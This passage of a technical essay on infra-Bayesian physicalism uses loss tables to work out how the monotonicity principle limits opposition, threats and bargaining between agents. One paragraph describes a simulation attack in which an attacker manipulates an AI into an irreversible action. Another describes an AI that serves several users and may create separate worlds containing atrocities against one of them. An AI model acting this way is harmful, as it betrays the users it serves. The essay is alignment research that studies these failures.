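Suppose the modeller writes the opponent's loss down anyway. Under the liberal bridge transform, she might as well have written its monotone correction, which assumes the worst about what else the universe might be running. (The exception from before, about an agent's own unrealised choices, still applies.) If $L$ satisfies the principle, its lowest value for given outputs is at $\{y\}$, so the corrected loss of the opponent is

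$$(c-L)^{\max}(y,\alpha)=c-\min_{y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\alpha')=c-L(y,\{y\}).$$

This doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The opponent cares about the outputs as he did before, but becomes indifferent to what the universe runs. To show both effects, suppose that Alice also loses 2 if the output of $p$ is 1, and let Boris's loss be 3 minus hers.

| Pair $(y,\alpha)$ | Does the universe run $p$? | Alice's loss | Boris's loss as written | Boris's corrected loss |
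|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\{0\})$ | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $(1,\{1\})$ | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,\{0,1\})$ | no | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $(1,\{0,1\})$ | no | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Boris still prefers the output 1, but no longer cares whether $p$ runs. The losses now add up to 3 when $p$ runs and 4 when it doesn't.

The two players differ because their worst cases are opposite. Kosoy told Filan that under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the universe runs the fewest computations. Alice can improve this worst case, for instance by building a machine that has to run $p$. Boris's worst case is that the universe runs everything, and he can't improve it because the liberal transform never excludes that possibility.

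Often neither player's loss satisfies the principle, because each wants some programs run and others not. Both losses then need correcting, and the corrected losses add up to

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)+(c-L)^{\max}(y,\alpha)=c+\Big(\max_{y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\alpha')-\min_{y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\alpha')\Big).$$

The term in brackets is zero when the universe runs everything, and it can only grow as the universe runs less. For example, suppose Alice wants $p$ to run and another program $q$ not to run, while Boris wants the reverse. The table ignores outputs and partial information about them.

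| Programs the universe runs | Alice, as written | Boris, as written | Alice, corrected | Boris, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $q$ only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As written, the losses always add up to 2. After correction, Alice cares only about getting $p$ to run and Boris only about getting $q$ to run, so both agents are satisfied if the universe runs $p$ and $q$. A modeller who didn't notice this would think she was analysing a zero-sum game when her agents had no reason to oppose each other.

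### Two rooms

For a purely numerical case, let Alice be the agent that can see only a red room or a green room, with a loss that satisfies the principle. Let Boris's loss be 1 minus hers, so that he wants her to do badly. He isn't selfish, because his loss refers to the programs $R$ and $G$ in Alice's code.

| What Alice sees | Alice's loss | Boris's loss as written | Boris's corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
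| Neither room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under his loss as written, Boris most wants Alice to see nothing, and would settle for her seeing only red. But he can never rule out that copies of her somewhere see both rooms, which is the worst outcome for him, so his corrected loss is 0.9 in every row. He wouldn't press a button that stopped her from ever seeing the green room if pressing it added 0.01 to his loss.

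An agent that liked green rooms and hated red ones kept one of its two concerns after correction, but Boris keeps neither because his opponent gains from both rooms. If the opponent of an admissible agent cares about computation at all, he always wants less of it, and the correction removes that preference.

### Would another decision theory about copies help?

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an essay critical of the theory, argues that the problem also arises without physicalism. In its example, an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks. It therefore supposes that quarks already contain an enormous number of copies of this person suffering in the same way, and no copies of the child enjoying the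 ice cream. If one more identical copy makes things almost no worse, the agent accepts the trade. It acts as if no event had negative value, as Boris does after the correction.

The essay's argument works only if the badness of $n$ identical copies grows less than proportionally to $n$. Suppose there are already a million hidden copies. If badness grows with the square root of $n$, another copy adds about 0.0005, compared with 1 for the first. If badness is proportional to $n$, every copy adds 1. An agent who knew some upper limit on the number of hidden copies would then still have a reason not to create another. So Boris could keep his motive if his loss counted copies. But a physicalist loss can't count them, and the essay acknowledges that physicalism would need reworking to allow it.

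Kosoy replied that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. She and Appel assumed this to get the two refinement properties, which she conjectures matter for learning, though she doesn't know whether they are necessary. The problem seems to come from this assumption. A Cartesian agent whose credal set excludes hidden copies can oppose Alice without difficulty, even if further copies would add nothing to its loss.

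In the discussion of the essay, one reader concluded that an agent which always assumes the worst would happily do horrible things, since they would still be better than what it assumes. Another replied that the agent would soon see that the chair in its room isn't broken, so it would have no reason to break it. That is correct for chairs, which the agent can observe. But a physicalist agent with the liberal transform can't learn from any observation that the universe *isn't* running some program out of sight. Boris therefore can't collect evidence that $p$ isn't running, although Alice can collect evidence that it is.

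### Opposition about outputs

The principle compares only pairs with the same $y$, so it does not restrict how a loss varies with the outputs. Suppose Alice and Boris are programs that each output heads or tails when told that a game of matching pennies has begun. Alice loses 1 if their outputs differ, and Boris loses 1 if they match. Both losses depend only on $y$, so they pass the test, and they always add up to 1.

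But the losses are the same whether or not anyone plays the game. If Boris locks Alice out of the room and neither program ever runs, the agent whose choice would have lost still has a loss of 1. So neither agent can care whether the game takes place. If Alice preferred that a game she would win be played, Boris would have to prefer that it not be played for their losses to be exactly opposed, and his loss would then fail the test. For the same reason, they can't be opposed about a prize if enjoying it involves running any computation that matters to them.

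Many disagreements about outputs are also over results that neither agent can change. One of the computations listed in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* checks whether 13,872,901,381 is prime. Alice could lose 1 if it is, and Boris could lose 1 if it isn't. Their interests would be perfectly opposed, but neither could influence the answer because it is a mathematical fact.

When Kosoy explained the principle to a reader, she set aside the dependence on outputs and remarked that including it didn't seem to change the picture qualitatively. The earlier table with outputs is consistent with her remark. If $p$'s output is 1, Alice loses 2 when $p$ runs and 3 when it doesn't, so she wants it to run. She loses only 1 if $p$ doesn't run and its output is 0, but that case also differs in what $p$ would output. When the agents can't affect the output, they only choose between pairs with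 the same $y$, and there the principle applies in full.

The exception is the agents' own code, along with any program whose output depends on it. An agent chooses the outputs of its own program, so opponents can compete over how each of them would act. This is enough for the abstract structure of a game like matching pennies or chess, but not for most of what people fight about, such as whether someone lives or a painting survives.

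Two agents with physicalist losses also can't be opposed over how the universe carries out its computations, with or without the monotonicity principle, because the domain of their losses doesn't include that information. When Filan asked Kosoy to compare a quantum universe that simulates a classical one with a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, she agreed that a physicalist loss can't really distinguish them.

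### Opposition between states that don't contain each other

The test assumes that the losses have to add up to a constant at *every* pair $(y,\alpha)$, but a modeller may care about only some of these pairs. The universe runs a program in "green only" that it doesn't run in "red only", and vice versa, so the principle doesn't compare these two states directly. Alice can lose 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second while Boris loses 0.8 and 0.2, as long as his losses for "neither" and "both" also obey the principle.

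He can always find such losses. Let $S$ be the set of pairs on which the modeller wants opposition, and let $\ell$ be the non-negative loss she has in mind for one player there. If $\ell$ satisfies the principle within $S$, we can extend it to all other pairs by

$$L(y,\alpha)=\max\{\ell(y,\beta)\;:\;(y,\beta)\in S,\ \beta\subseteq\alpha\},$$

with a loss of 0 if there is no such $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ can only add candidates to the maximum, so $L$ obeys the principle everywhere, and it agrees with $\ell$ on $S$. For Boris the formula gives 0.8 for "neither" and 0 for "both".

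| What Alice sees | Alice's loss | Boris's admissible loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Red only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

More generally, two admissible losses can be opposed on $S$ if and only if each takes equal values at any two pairs in $S$ that have the same outputs and nested sets of manifest facts. If $S$ contains every pair, the losses can depend only on the outputs. If no pair in $S$ is nested in another, the test places no restriction on the losses.

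Alice and Boris can disagree a little more when information is partial. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, and true outputs 00, the manifest facts could be $\{00,01\}$ if only the first program has run, $\{00,10\}$ if only the second has, or $\{00,11\}$ if the world shows only that the outputs agree. None of these sets contains another, so Alice and Boris can rank all three in opposite orders.

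Hidden copies do not spoil this. Neither player can ever rule out that Alice sees both rooms, but both losses are now lowest in that case, so it never determines either player's worst case. If physics guarantees that Alice sees the green room, her worst-case loss is 0.2 and Boris's is 0.8, which add up to 1 just as the losses do. The guarantee is essential because if she might see neither room, that outcome could be bad for both players.

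Conflicts over scarce resources often have this form. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent who wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which it can define them, and then wants the universe to run computations of that physics that contain many paperclips. Suppose Alice wants paperclips, Boris wants staples, and there are a hundred pieces of wire, each enough for one paperclip or one staple. If the universe runs only a history with $k$ paperclips and $100-k$ staples, let Alice's loss be $100-k$ and Boris's be $k$. Histories with different values of $k$ are different computations, and running one doesn't include running another, so these losses can be exactly opposed.

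Kosoy has suggested that scarcity might explain some of our apparent preferences against things. If the universe can run only a limited number of computations, an agent that values some of them has a reason to object to others that take their place. This explanation wouldn't apply to a player who dislikes paperclips for their own sake, since he would gain nothing from leaving the wire unused.

The conflict over the wire also lasts only while the players can't have both histories. A physicalist agent doesn't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. If someone built a computer that could simulate one history with a hundred paperclips and another with a hundred staples, and each player counted only their own best history, both losses would fall to 0.

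## Analysing a contest between agents that obey the requirement

The players who fought over the wire had exactly opposed losses until someone built a computer that could run the history each player preferred. So to tell whether a contest between admissible agents is zero-sum, a modeller has to know both the players' losses and what the players can get the universe to run.

Kosoy has mostly written about games and physicalism separately. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, she studies games between agents that learn from the moves they see. But her definition of a selfish physicalist loss is enough to analyse a simple contest.

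### A procedure

1. For each combination of the players' policies, list the pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which the universe runs as little as the physics allows.
2. Draw an arrow from each pair to every pair with the same outputs in which the universe runs more.
3. Write down both losses and check that neither rises along any arrow.
4. Find the pairs that the players rank in opposite orders. No arrow can connect two such pairs.
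5. Work out which pairs the players can bring about or prevent. If the losses add up to a constant on all the pairs within reach, solve an ordinary zero-sum game. Otherwise, look for pairs that both players want or both fear.

Step 1 leaves out the pairs in which the universe runs more than it has to. These pairs always remain possible under the liberal bridge transform, but an admissible loss is never higher in them than in the pairs that are kept, so they don't affect the worst case. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the same choice when it models an agent in a quantum world. It is always possible that a copy of the agent with a given history exists, so the informative number is the highest probability that *no* copy has that history.

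### One match

Two selfish programs, A and B, run on the same machine and play one match. Each chooses to attack or wait without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the probability that B wins.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A waits | 0.3 | 0 |

A referee tells both players the result, and each makes a final response, which ends its life. The universe therefore runs A's code on the news that A won and B's code on the news that B lost, or the reverse. A life has a loss of 0 if it ends in a win and 1 if it ends in a defeat. Each agent's physicalist loss is that of its copy with the lowest loss, or 1 if it has no copies.

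| What the universe runs | A's loss | B's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match that A wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A match that B wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For given outputs, the arrows run from "neither agent" to each single result, and from each single result to "both results". Each arrow leads to a row where at least one player does better and neither does worse, so the players agree that the last row is the worst and that no row is better than the third. They disagree only about the first two rows.

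If the machine is certain to run one complete match and nothing else, only those two rows are possible and the game is zero-sum. With private randomisation, A should attack with probability 1/2 and B with probability 2/3. B then wins with probability 0.2, and neither player can do better by changing strategy. A's expected loss is 0.2 and B's is 0.8.

If we add a second room where the referee announces the opposite result to fresh copies of both programs, each agent has a copy that hears it has won, so both losses are 0 however they play. The copies must be fresh because a player who wins one match and then loses another has a single history that includes a defeat. The second room must also differ from the first. Repeating the match with the same moves and the same luck would add nothing, because a physicalist agent doesn't count identical histories twice.

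The conflict can also fade gradually. Suppose the machine runs $n$ matches between fresh copies, with independent luck and randomisation. A has a loss of 1 only if it loses every match, which has probability $0.2^n$. The corresponding probability for B is $0.8^n$.

| Number of matches | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
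| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The players' best strategies stay the same, because each still wants the highest possible probability of winning every match. But the players have less and less at stake, especially the stronger one.

If a quantum event decides a match, that single match might have both results. In the toy model of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the universe can run copies of an agent with several different histories at once, and a policy's worst-case physicalist loss can differ from the expected loss in textbook quantum mechanics. The losses of 0.2 and 0.8 would then be only a first guess. But the conflict wouldn't simply vanish, because a player who is almost sure to lose can't count on having a copy that wins. The same paper proves that if an event is very unlikely by the usual quantum rule, the highest probability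 that no copy of the agent experiences it is close to 1.

Even when both players want the second room, they may disagree about who should build it. Suppose either player can build it before the match, but doing so adds 0.1 to the builder's loss.

| Who builds the room | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

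Each player would like the other to build. But if neither knows what the other will do, the worst case of not building is that the other doesn't build either, so both build and one of them wastes the effort. If building lowered the builder's payoff by 0.3, A would rather play the match than build. Only B would build, because it is the weaker player and has more to lose from a real contest.

### Threats and bargaining

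Suppose there is no second room, and either player can switch the machine off before the referee announces the result. If one does, both lives stop early. The selfish loss of an unfinished life is the loss under its worst possible continuation, so both agents have a loss of 1, the same as if they had never existed.

B can use the switch to bargain. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes bargaining as each player choosing a fallback strategy to use if they fail to agree. The two strategies together determine the disagreement point. Under a symmetric bargaining rule, the players then maximise their total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. With losses instead of payoffs, they minimise the total loss and split the saving equally.

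If B's fallback is to play the match, the disagreement point is $(0.2, 0.8)$. The total expected loss is already 1, the lowest available, so an agreement cannot reduce it. If B's fallback is to use the switch, the disagreement point is $(1,1)$. An agreement then reduces the total by 1, and splitting this reduction equally leaves each player with an expected loss of 0.5, for instance by letting a fair coin decide the match. The threat therefore lowers B's expected loss by 0.3. Carrying it out would raise B's expected loss by only 0.2, from 0.8 to 1, but would raise A's by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.

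Whether A should give in is a separate question. In a discussion of how a powerful AI project should treat outsiders, Kosoy describes a threat as an attempt to shape people's incentives when they would be better off precommitting not to go along with it. B's offer fits this description. If A had committed to ignoring it and B knew this, B would have had no reason to touch the switch. Haggling wouldn't settle it, because haggling requires the same players to meet repeatedly, and carrying out the threat would end the series.

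A Cartesian modeller could give B something worse to threaten by supposing that a life can also end in torture, with a loss of 10. The monotonicity principle allows this only if never existing also has a loss of at least 10. Under the selfish loss, a life that stops early also has a loss of 10, because it might have ended in torture. So no threat is worse than non-existence, but only because the loss for non-existence rises to match that of the worst life. If both agents could suffer torture, the disagreement point moves to $(10,10)$, which makes a breakdown in the talks far worse for them, while the equal split still leaves each with a loss of 0.5.

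The player whose worst possible life is worse is in the weaker position. If only A could suffer torture, A would lose 10 from the switch and B would lose 1. Without side payments, A could offer at most to concede the match, and would still much prefer that to having B use the switch.

B might instead capture a copy of A and threaten to mistreat it. Suppose the captive's life has a loss of 0.2 if B treats it well and 0.9 if B treats it badly. The table shows how A's loss depends on whether A has another copy elsewhere.

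| A's other copy | B treats the captive well | B treats it badly | B deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One with a loss of 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One with a loss of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If A has no other copy, it would accept an extra loss of up to 0.7 to prevent the mistreatment. If it has a copy with a loss of 0.3, it would accept at most 0.1, and if the copy is better off, it would accept none. The best defence against kidnapping is therefore to keep a copy somewhere safe. A has to be sure that the copy exists, because in the worst case any copy A is unsure of doesn't exist.

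The exact numbers depend on Kosoy and Appel's choice to count only the best-off copy. If A's loss added up contributions from many programs, mistreating the captive could matter even when another copy was doing better. But under any admissible loss, running the captive badly can't be worse for A than not running it, so B can only withhold a benefit.

This also limits what a simulator can do to a selfish physicalist agent A, which counts simulated experiences as its own. An opponent can bribe A by running A's code in a pleasant simulation, which can lower A's loss. But it can't blackmail A by threatening to create new copies in an unpleasant simulation, because adding those copies can't raise A's loss.

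A simulator might also try to deceive. Kosoy and Appel (2021) describe an attack in which an agent in one universe simulates the surroundings of a Cartesian AI in another. The AI must consider that it may be inside the simulation, and the attacker arranges for this to be the simpler explanation of what the AI sees. At a moment of its choosing, the attacker makes the simulation depart from reality to lead the AI to do something irreversible. Kosoy and Appel write that such attacks remain possible against physicalist agents, but that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They expect this to allow defences that require several hypotheses to agree.

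### Wanting suffering and wanting not to exist

The monotonicity principle allows an agent to want someone else to suffer. It rules out only the victim's wish that the suffering not happen, so the limits on threats don't imply that agents are less cruel.

Suppose one program computes a life in which a victim suffers, and another computes a life in which the victim does well. A tormentor's loss is 0 if the universe runs the life of suffering and 1 otherwise. This loss never rises when the universe runs more programs, so it is admissible. The victim would rather not exist than live the life of suffering, whether alone or along with the good life. This preference violates the principle. The last column gives the monotone correction of the victim's loss.

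| Lives the universe runs | Tormentor's loss | Victim's loss as written | Victim's corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suffering only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good life only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the correction, the victim cares only about whether the universe runs the good life. If that life isn't available, the victim wouldn't accept an extra loss of even 0.01 to destroy the tormentor's machine. If destroying the machine adds no loss, the victim's one bargaining move is to threaten to destroy it unless the tormentor also runs the good life. It can make this threat because it is indifferent between suffering and not existing.

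The tormentor should accept, because running both lives gives each agent its lowest possible loss. Under the victim's original loss, though, this outcome is worse than never having lived. The procedure gives the correct result for the corrected agents, who have no conflict, but the correction has removed the conflict the modeller wanted to study.

### Separate worlds as a compromise

An AI that represents several people with admissible losses could reach the same kind of bargain on their behalf. The bargain might lead it to create the separate worlds that Kosoy and Appel warned of, one of which contains atrocities against another user.

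To put numbers on this, suppose the AI can create one shared world for Alice and Bob or a private world for each.

| World | Alice's loss | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 2 | 2 |
| Alice's ideal world | 0 | 10 |
| Bob's ideal world | 4 | 0 |

If the AI physicalises each user's loss as Kosoy and Appel propose, it counts only the best world for that user. It therefore assigns each user a loss of 2 for the shared world and 0 for the two private worlds. If Alice and Bob actually care about the average loss across all the worlds that exist, the private worlds give Alice a loss of 2 and Bob a loss of 5, so Alice is no better off than in the shared world and Bob is much worse off.

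Giving Bob's interests more weight wouldn't help. The AI believes the private worlds are perfect for both users, so it prefers them under any positive weights. Scarcity could help. If the private worlds had to share resources, so that each was half as large and gave its owner a loss of 3, the AI would choose the shared world. But the private worlds could be two sealed simulations on one computer, because physicalist losses are the same for a world and a simulation of it.

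In her shortform, Kosoy later proposed PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance"), a design that has to combine people's preferences in this way. The AI uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs, and a mathematical measure of intelligence to work out which of those programs are agents and what they want. It then looks for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing. It discards any hypothesis in which some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a malign simulation. Finally, it follows an aggregate of the human precursors' utility functions. If those functions obey the monotonicity principle and the aggregate is a weighted sum, the AI has the same reason to build separate worlds.

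Kosoy and Appel's view that the practical damage might be small rests on a toy model in which the AI learns a single user's preferences over the history of a simple simulated world and acts on the monotone version. Even so, their default conclusion was that alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its users want) needs at least a more general theory. They thought the problems might be milder if the AI imitated people instead of learning their loss functions, but called for a more careful analysis because they could easily have overlooked other ways for it to fail.

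Their reassurance is much less convincing for an AI that serves many people, some of whom want things that others can't bear. Such an AI routinely has to deal with disagreements between users. When Bob objects to Alice's world, he wants certain computations not to run, and no admissible loss can express that preference.

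## Expressing opposition without changing the framework

Bob's objection to Alice's private world and Boris's wish that the program $p$ not run are ordinary human preferences. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed four ways to respond to people seeming to have such preferences. One was to change the bridge transform by keeping only its maximal points. The other three leave the transform unchanged: perhaps people aren't perfect physicalists, perhaps they don't fully believe in death, or perhaps we should accept the odd consequences of the monotonicity principle. Kosoy later gave a longer list to a reader who asked how the framework could model humans.

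A modeller could use any of these ideas to build a substitute for Boris, but the substitute would behave differently if someone offered to build a sealed machine that runs $p$ and changes nothing else. Boris would accept a small loss to stop the machine from being built. An agent with an admissible loss never would, because under each of its hypotheses the machine only adds a computation, which can't raise its loss. It can oppose $p$ only if it believes that running $p$ changes something else.

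### What the program displaces

Kosoy told another reader that one way to build an admissible loss is to add up contributions from programs. If we ignore outputs and partial information, such a loss has the form

$$L(\alpha)=c-\sum_r w_r\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the universe runs } r\},\qquad w_r\ge 0,$$

with $c$ at least as large as the sum of the weights. Alice has $w_p=1$. Boris would need $w_p=-1$, which the principle forbids. The closest he can come is to give $p$ no weight and put his weight on some other program $r$ that can't run if $p$ does.

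| Programs the universe runs | Alice's loss | Boris's loss as written | Loss of a substitute who wants $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The substitute behaves like Boris as long as the universe must run exactly one of the two programs. If Alice finds a way to run both, the substitute is satisfied but Boris is not.

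Kosoy argues that only a limited number of computations can ever run in the universe, because its expansion is accelerating. This scarcity makes every program a possible rival of every other. A physicalist agent can mostly ignore the possibility of an infinite universe, because such a universe tends to run every computation, and then the agent's actions don't affect its loss. Hidden computations don't weaken the argument, because an admissible agent's worst case excludes them.

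The resulting opposition may be very weak. Suppose there is room for 1,000 programs of equal size, and the substitute values 1,000 different programs, each of which lowers its loss by 0.001. If $p$ replaces one of them, the substitute's loss rises by 0.001 while Alice gains 1. The substitute would object just as much to any other program of the same size that is useless to it, so the limited room gives it no particular reason to oppose $p$.

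*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* says Kosoy has sometimes argued similarly that an AI that obeys the principle might create little suffering, because it could use the same resources to create happiness. The essay strongly rejects this reasoning. As the example suggests, one good reason to be wary of it is that such an AI would treat suffering as no worse than an empty calculation.

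### What follows death

Kosoy and Appel's argument about death starts from the fact that an agent can die only once. The agent can't have learned from its own experience what happens after death, and unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to something happening. An agent with an admissible loss can then prefer death to suffering.

Suppose a selfish agent has a loss of 1 if its life simply ends, and 0.9 if it suffers until the time horizon. It gives equal probabilities to two hypotheses. Under the first, death is the end. Under the second, a pleasant life follows, with a loss of 0.2. The expected loss from dying is

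$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6,$$

so the agent chooses death over suffering. Its loss is still monotone, because the outcome in which the universe runs least of its code is the worst one.

In general, let $q$ be the prior probability of a sequel with loss $\ell$, and let $s$ be the loss from suffering. The agent prefers death if

$$q(1-\ell)>1-s.$$

In the example, the probability $q$ has to exceed 1/8. If suffering had a loss of 0.99, it would only have to exceed 1/80. The explanation therefore works best for extreme suffering, which is also where people most often say that death would be better.

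The agent must hold the two possibilities as separate hypotheses with prior probabilities. If it puts them into one credal set, its worst case after dying is a loss of 1, and it chooses to suffer. Evidence can also change its choice. If $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss from dying rises to 0.92, slightly more than the loss from suffering. An opponent who wanted to keep this agent alive and suffering would only need to give it a good argument against an afterlife. The explanation also fits badly with people who are certain that death is the end and still think some lives are worse than none.

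Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents. In the conflict over $p$, Boris would expect something he values to follow if $p$ never runs. What follows would then serve as $r$, and any disagreement with Alice would last only as long as he holds this belief. Kosoy's longer list includes a suggestion with the same structure, that people who thought long enough would come to believe in a simulator or a deity, and would be right to. Boris might then oppose $p$ because he expects the simulator to run $r$ only in worlds without $p$.

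A belief in a sequel also can't explain why anyone would object to creating an extra victim. The agent in the example would rather die than suffer, but it wouldn't give up anything to stop someone from creating a second copy of it that suffers, because its own prospects would stay the same.

### Opponents who aren't physicalists

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and it took many centuries for people to stop treating their own minds as metaphysically special. If so, we need a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe.

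In the earlier lamp example, suppose Boris's loss is 1 if he sees the lamp lit and 0 if he sees it dark. Adding computations does not change the physical state, so neither the liberal transform nor the monotonicity principle restricts this loss.

| Lamp | Alice's worst-case expected loss | Boris's loss from what he sees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output of $p$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable, but always lit | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
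| Always dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always dark, with the output in a hidden memory cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boris now has a reason to prefer a dark lamp, whatever he believes about other programs. He also passes the test of the machine if he can see the machine, but he has no reason to prevent a hidden one. Alice can satisfy both herself and Boris by running $p$ where he won't notice. Their losses are opposed only over outcomes in which what Boris sees depends on whether $p$ runs.

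There is another difficulty if Boris has two copies, one that sees a lit lamp and one that sees a dark one. To calculate his loss, the modeller has to know which copy he will turn out to be, and a physicalist hypothesis doesn't include that information. Kosoy and Appel suggest adding a "theory of epiphenomena" to predict it, but they don't give one. In a comment on the essay about monotonicity, Kosoy mentions a related idea, "transcartesian agents", as another way to explain or avoid the principle.

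Boris could also care about the physical world beyond what he sees. Kosoy and Appel considered giving each hypothesis a map $\nu$ from its physical states to a fixed list of states that matter to the agent. If the list contained "a machine is running $p$" and "no machine is running $p$", Boris's loss could directly oppose Alice's by being exactly 1 minus hers, at least for machines that the hypothesis describes.

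They rejected the map because it brings back the problems that physicalism was meant to solve. For instance, once a hypothesis contains a simple definition of paperclips, supposing that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red adds little complexity. Another universe could also imprint a false picture of ours on its microscopic details, so that a simple map would pick out that picture. The modeller gets an exact opponent but must also accept some very strange hypotheses.

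One of Kosoy's readers, without claiming much confidence, offered an evolutionary explanation of why people depart from the principle. Our ancestors sometimes faced dangers that would have left them almost no chance of passing on their genes, so evolution gave us a drive to avoid certain kinds of intense suffering almost regardless of the consequences. This drive usually keeps us alive, but it can be strong enough to make non-existence seem preferable. On this account, evolution would never have produced such a preference if it could have built brains with unlimited computing power.

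Even if this history is correct, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, since evolution also gave us the wish to live. The history matters even less for modelling a contest, because a person who will smash a machine to stop it from running $p$ is Alice's opponent however he came to have that preference.

### A different imaginary adversary

In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a reader proposed a change to the decision rule. The reader thought pessimism was usually sensible because most everyday surroundings are already well arranged, so random changes make them worse. But random changes can improve surroundings that an enemy has arranged. For example, if someone has filled in only wrong answers on a test with five choices per question, random changes will improve the score, because random guessing gets 20%.

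The reader's "Meso-Bayesian" agent has an imaginary adversary who pushes outcomes towards what randomness would eventually produce, instead of towards the worst case. To put this in terms of losses, let $b$ be the agent's loss in that random state. Among the expected losses that the agent considers possible under a policy, the adversary picks the one closest to $b$:

$$V_b(\pi)=\text{the point of }\Big[\min_{P\in K(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[L],\ \max_{P\in K(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\Big]\text{ closest to }b.$$

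(With an ultracontribution, we have to use only the measures of total mass 1, because the zero measure would otherwise make the minimum 0.)

If one player in a zero-sum game has the loss $L$ and the other has $c-L$, their random states have losses $b$ and $c-b$. If they also share a credal set, the same expected value of $L$ is closest to $b$ for both players, so their evaluations under this rule add up to $c$. In the chess endgame where B's probability of winning was between 0.3 and 0.6, a random state that gave each player a loss of 0.5 would make both indifferent to a draw, which they both preferred under the worst-case rule.

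The rule also restores Boris's motive. If random surroundings wouldn't run $p$, then $b$ is 0 for Boris and 1 for Alice.

| Lamp | Possible probabilities that $p$ runs | Alice's evaluation | Boris's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreliable | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always dark | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two players now rank the lamps in opposite orders, although Boris's loss violates the monotonicity principle and the transform is unchanged. Alice still reasons from her worst case, while Boris reasons from his best case and assumes that $p$ isn't running unless physics requires it.

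This makes him easy to deceive. If he learns that the machine with the dark lamp has a memory cell holding the output of $p$, his evaluation rises from 0 to 1. The new rule therefore lacks the refinement guarantee that Kosoy and Appel designed the liberal transform to protect. The reader acknowledged not knowing how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

The choice of $b$ is also a problem, because it is unclear what a random set of manifest facts would be, whereas random air or rubble is easy enough to imagine. If random surroundings would eventually run every program, $b$ would be 1 for Boris and 0 for Alice. Boris's evaluation would then be 1 for all three lamps and Alice's would be 0, so neither player would care which lamp they had.

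### Accepting the principle

Kosoy's strangest suggestion is that we may be confused when we think hell is worse than death. Perhaps people in hell have no experiences. Or perhaps only an agent's best-off future copy matters to it, and its experience can always pass into a "dead copy" if its life becomes worse than death.

We can turn the second idea into a formula by letting the agent count the best outcome that involves no more computation than the actual one:

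$$L^{\min}(y,\alpha)=\min\{L(y,\alpha')\;:\;\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\}.$$

This loss obeys the monotonicity principle, because when the universe runs more, the minimum covers more cases. The victim in the earlier example had a loss of 0.5 for not existing and 1 for a life of suffering. Under the new formula, the dead copy lowers the loss for suffering to 0.5, whereas the monotone correction raised the loss for not existing to 1. Either way the two losses are equal, so the victim has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Boris's loss becomes 0 whether or not $p$ runs, so he is as indifferent as he was when the correction made it 1.

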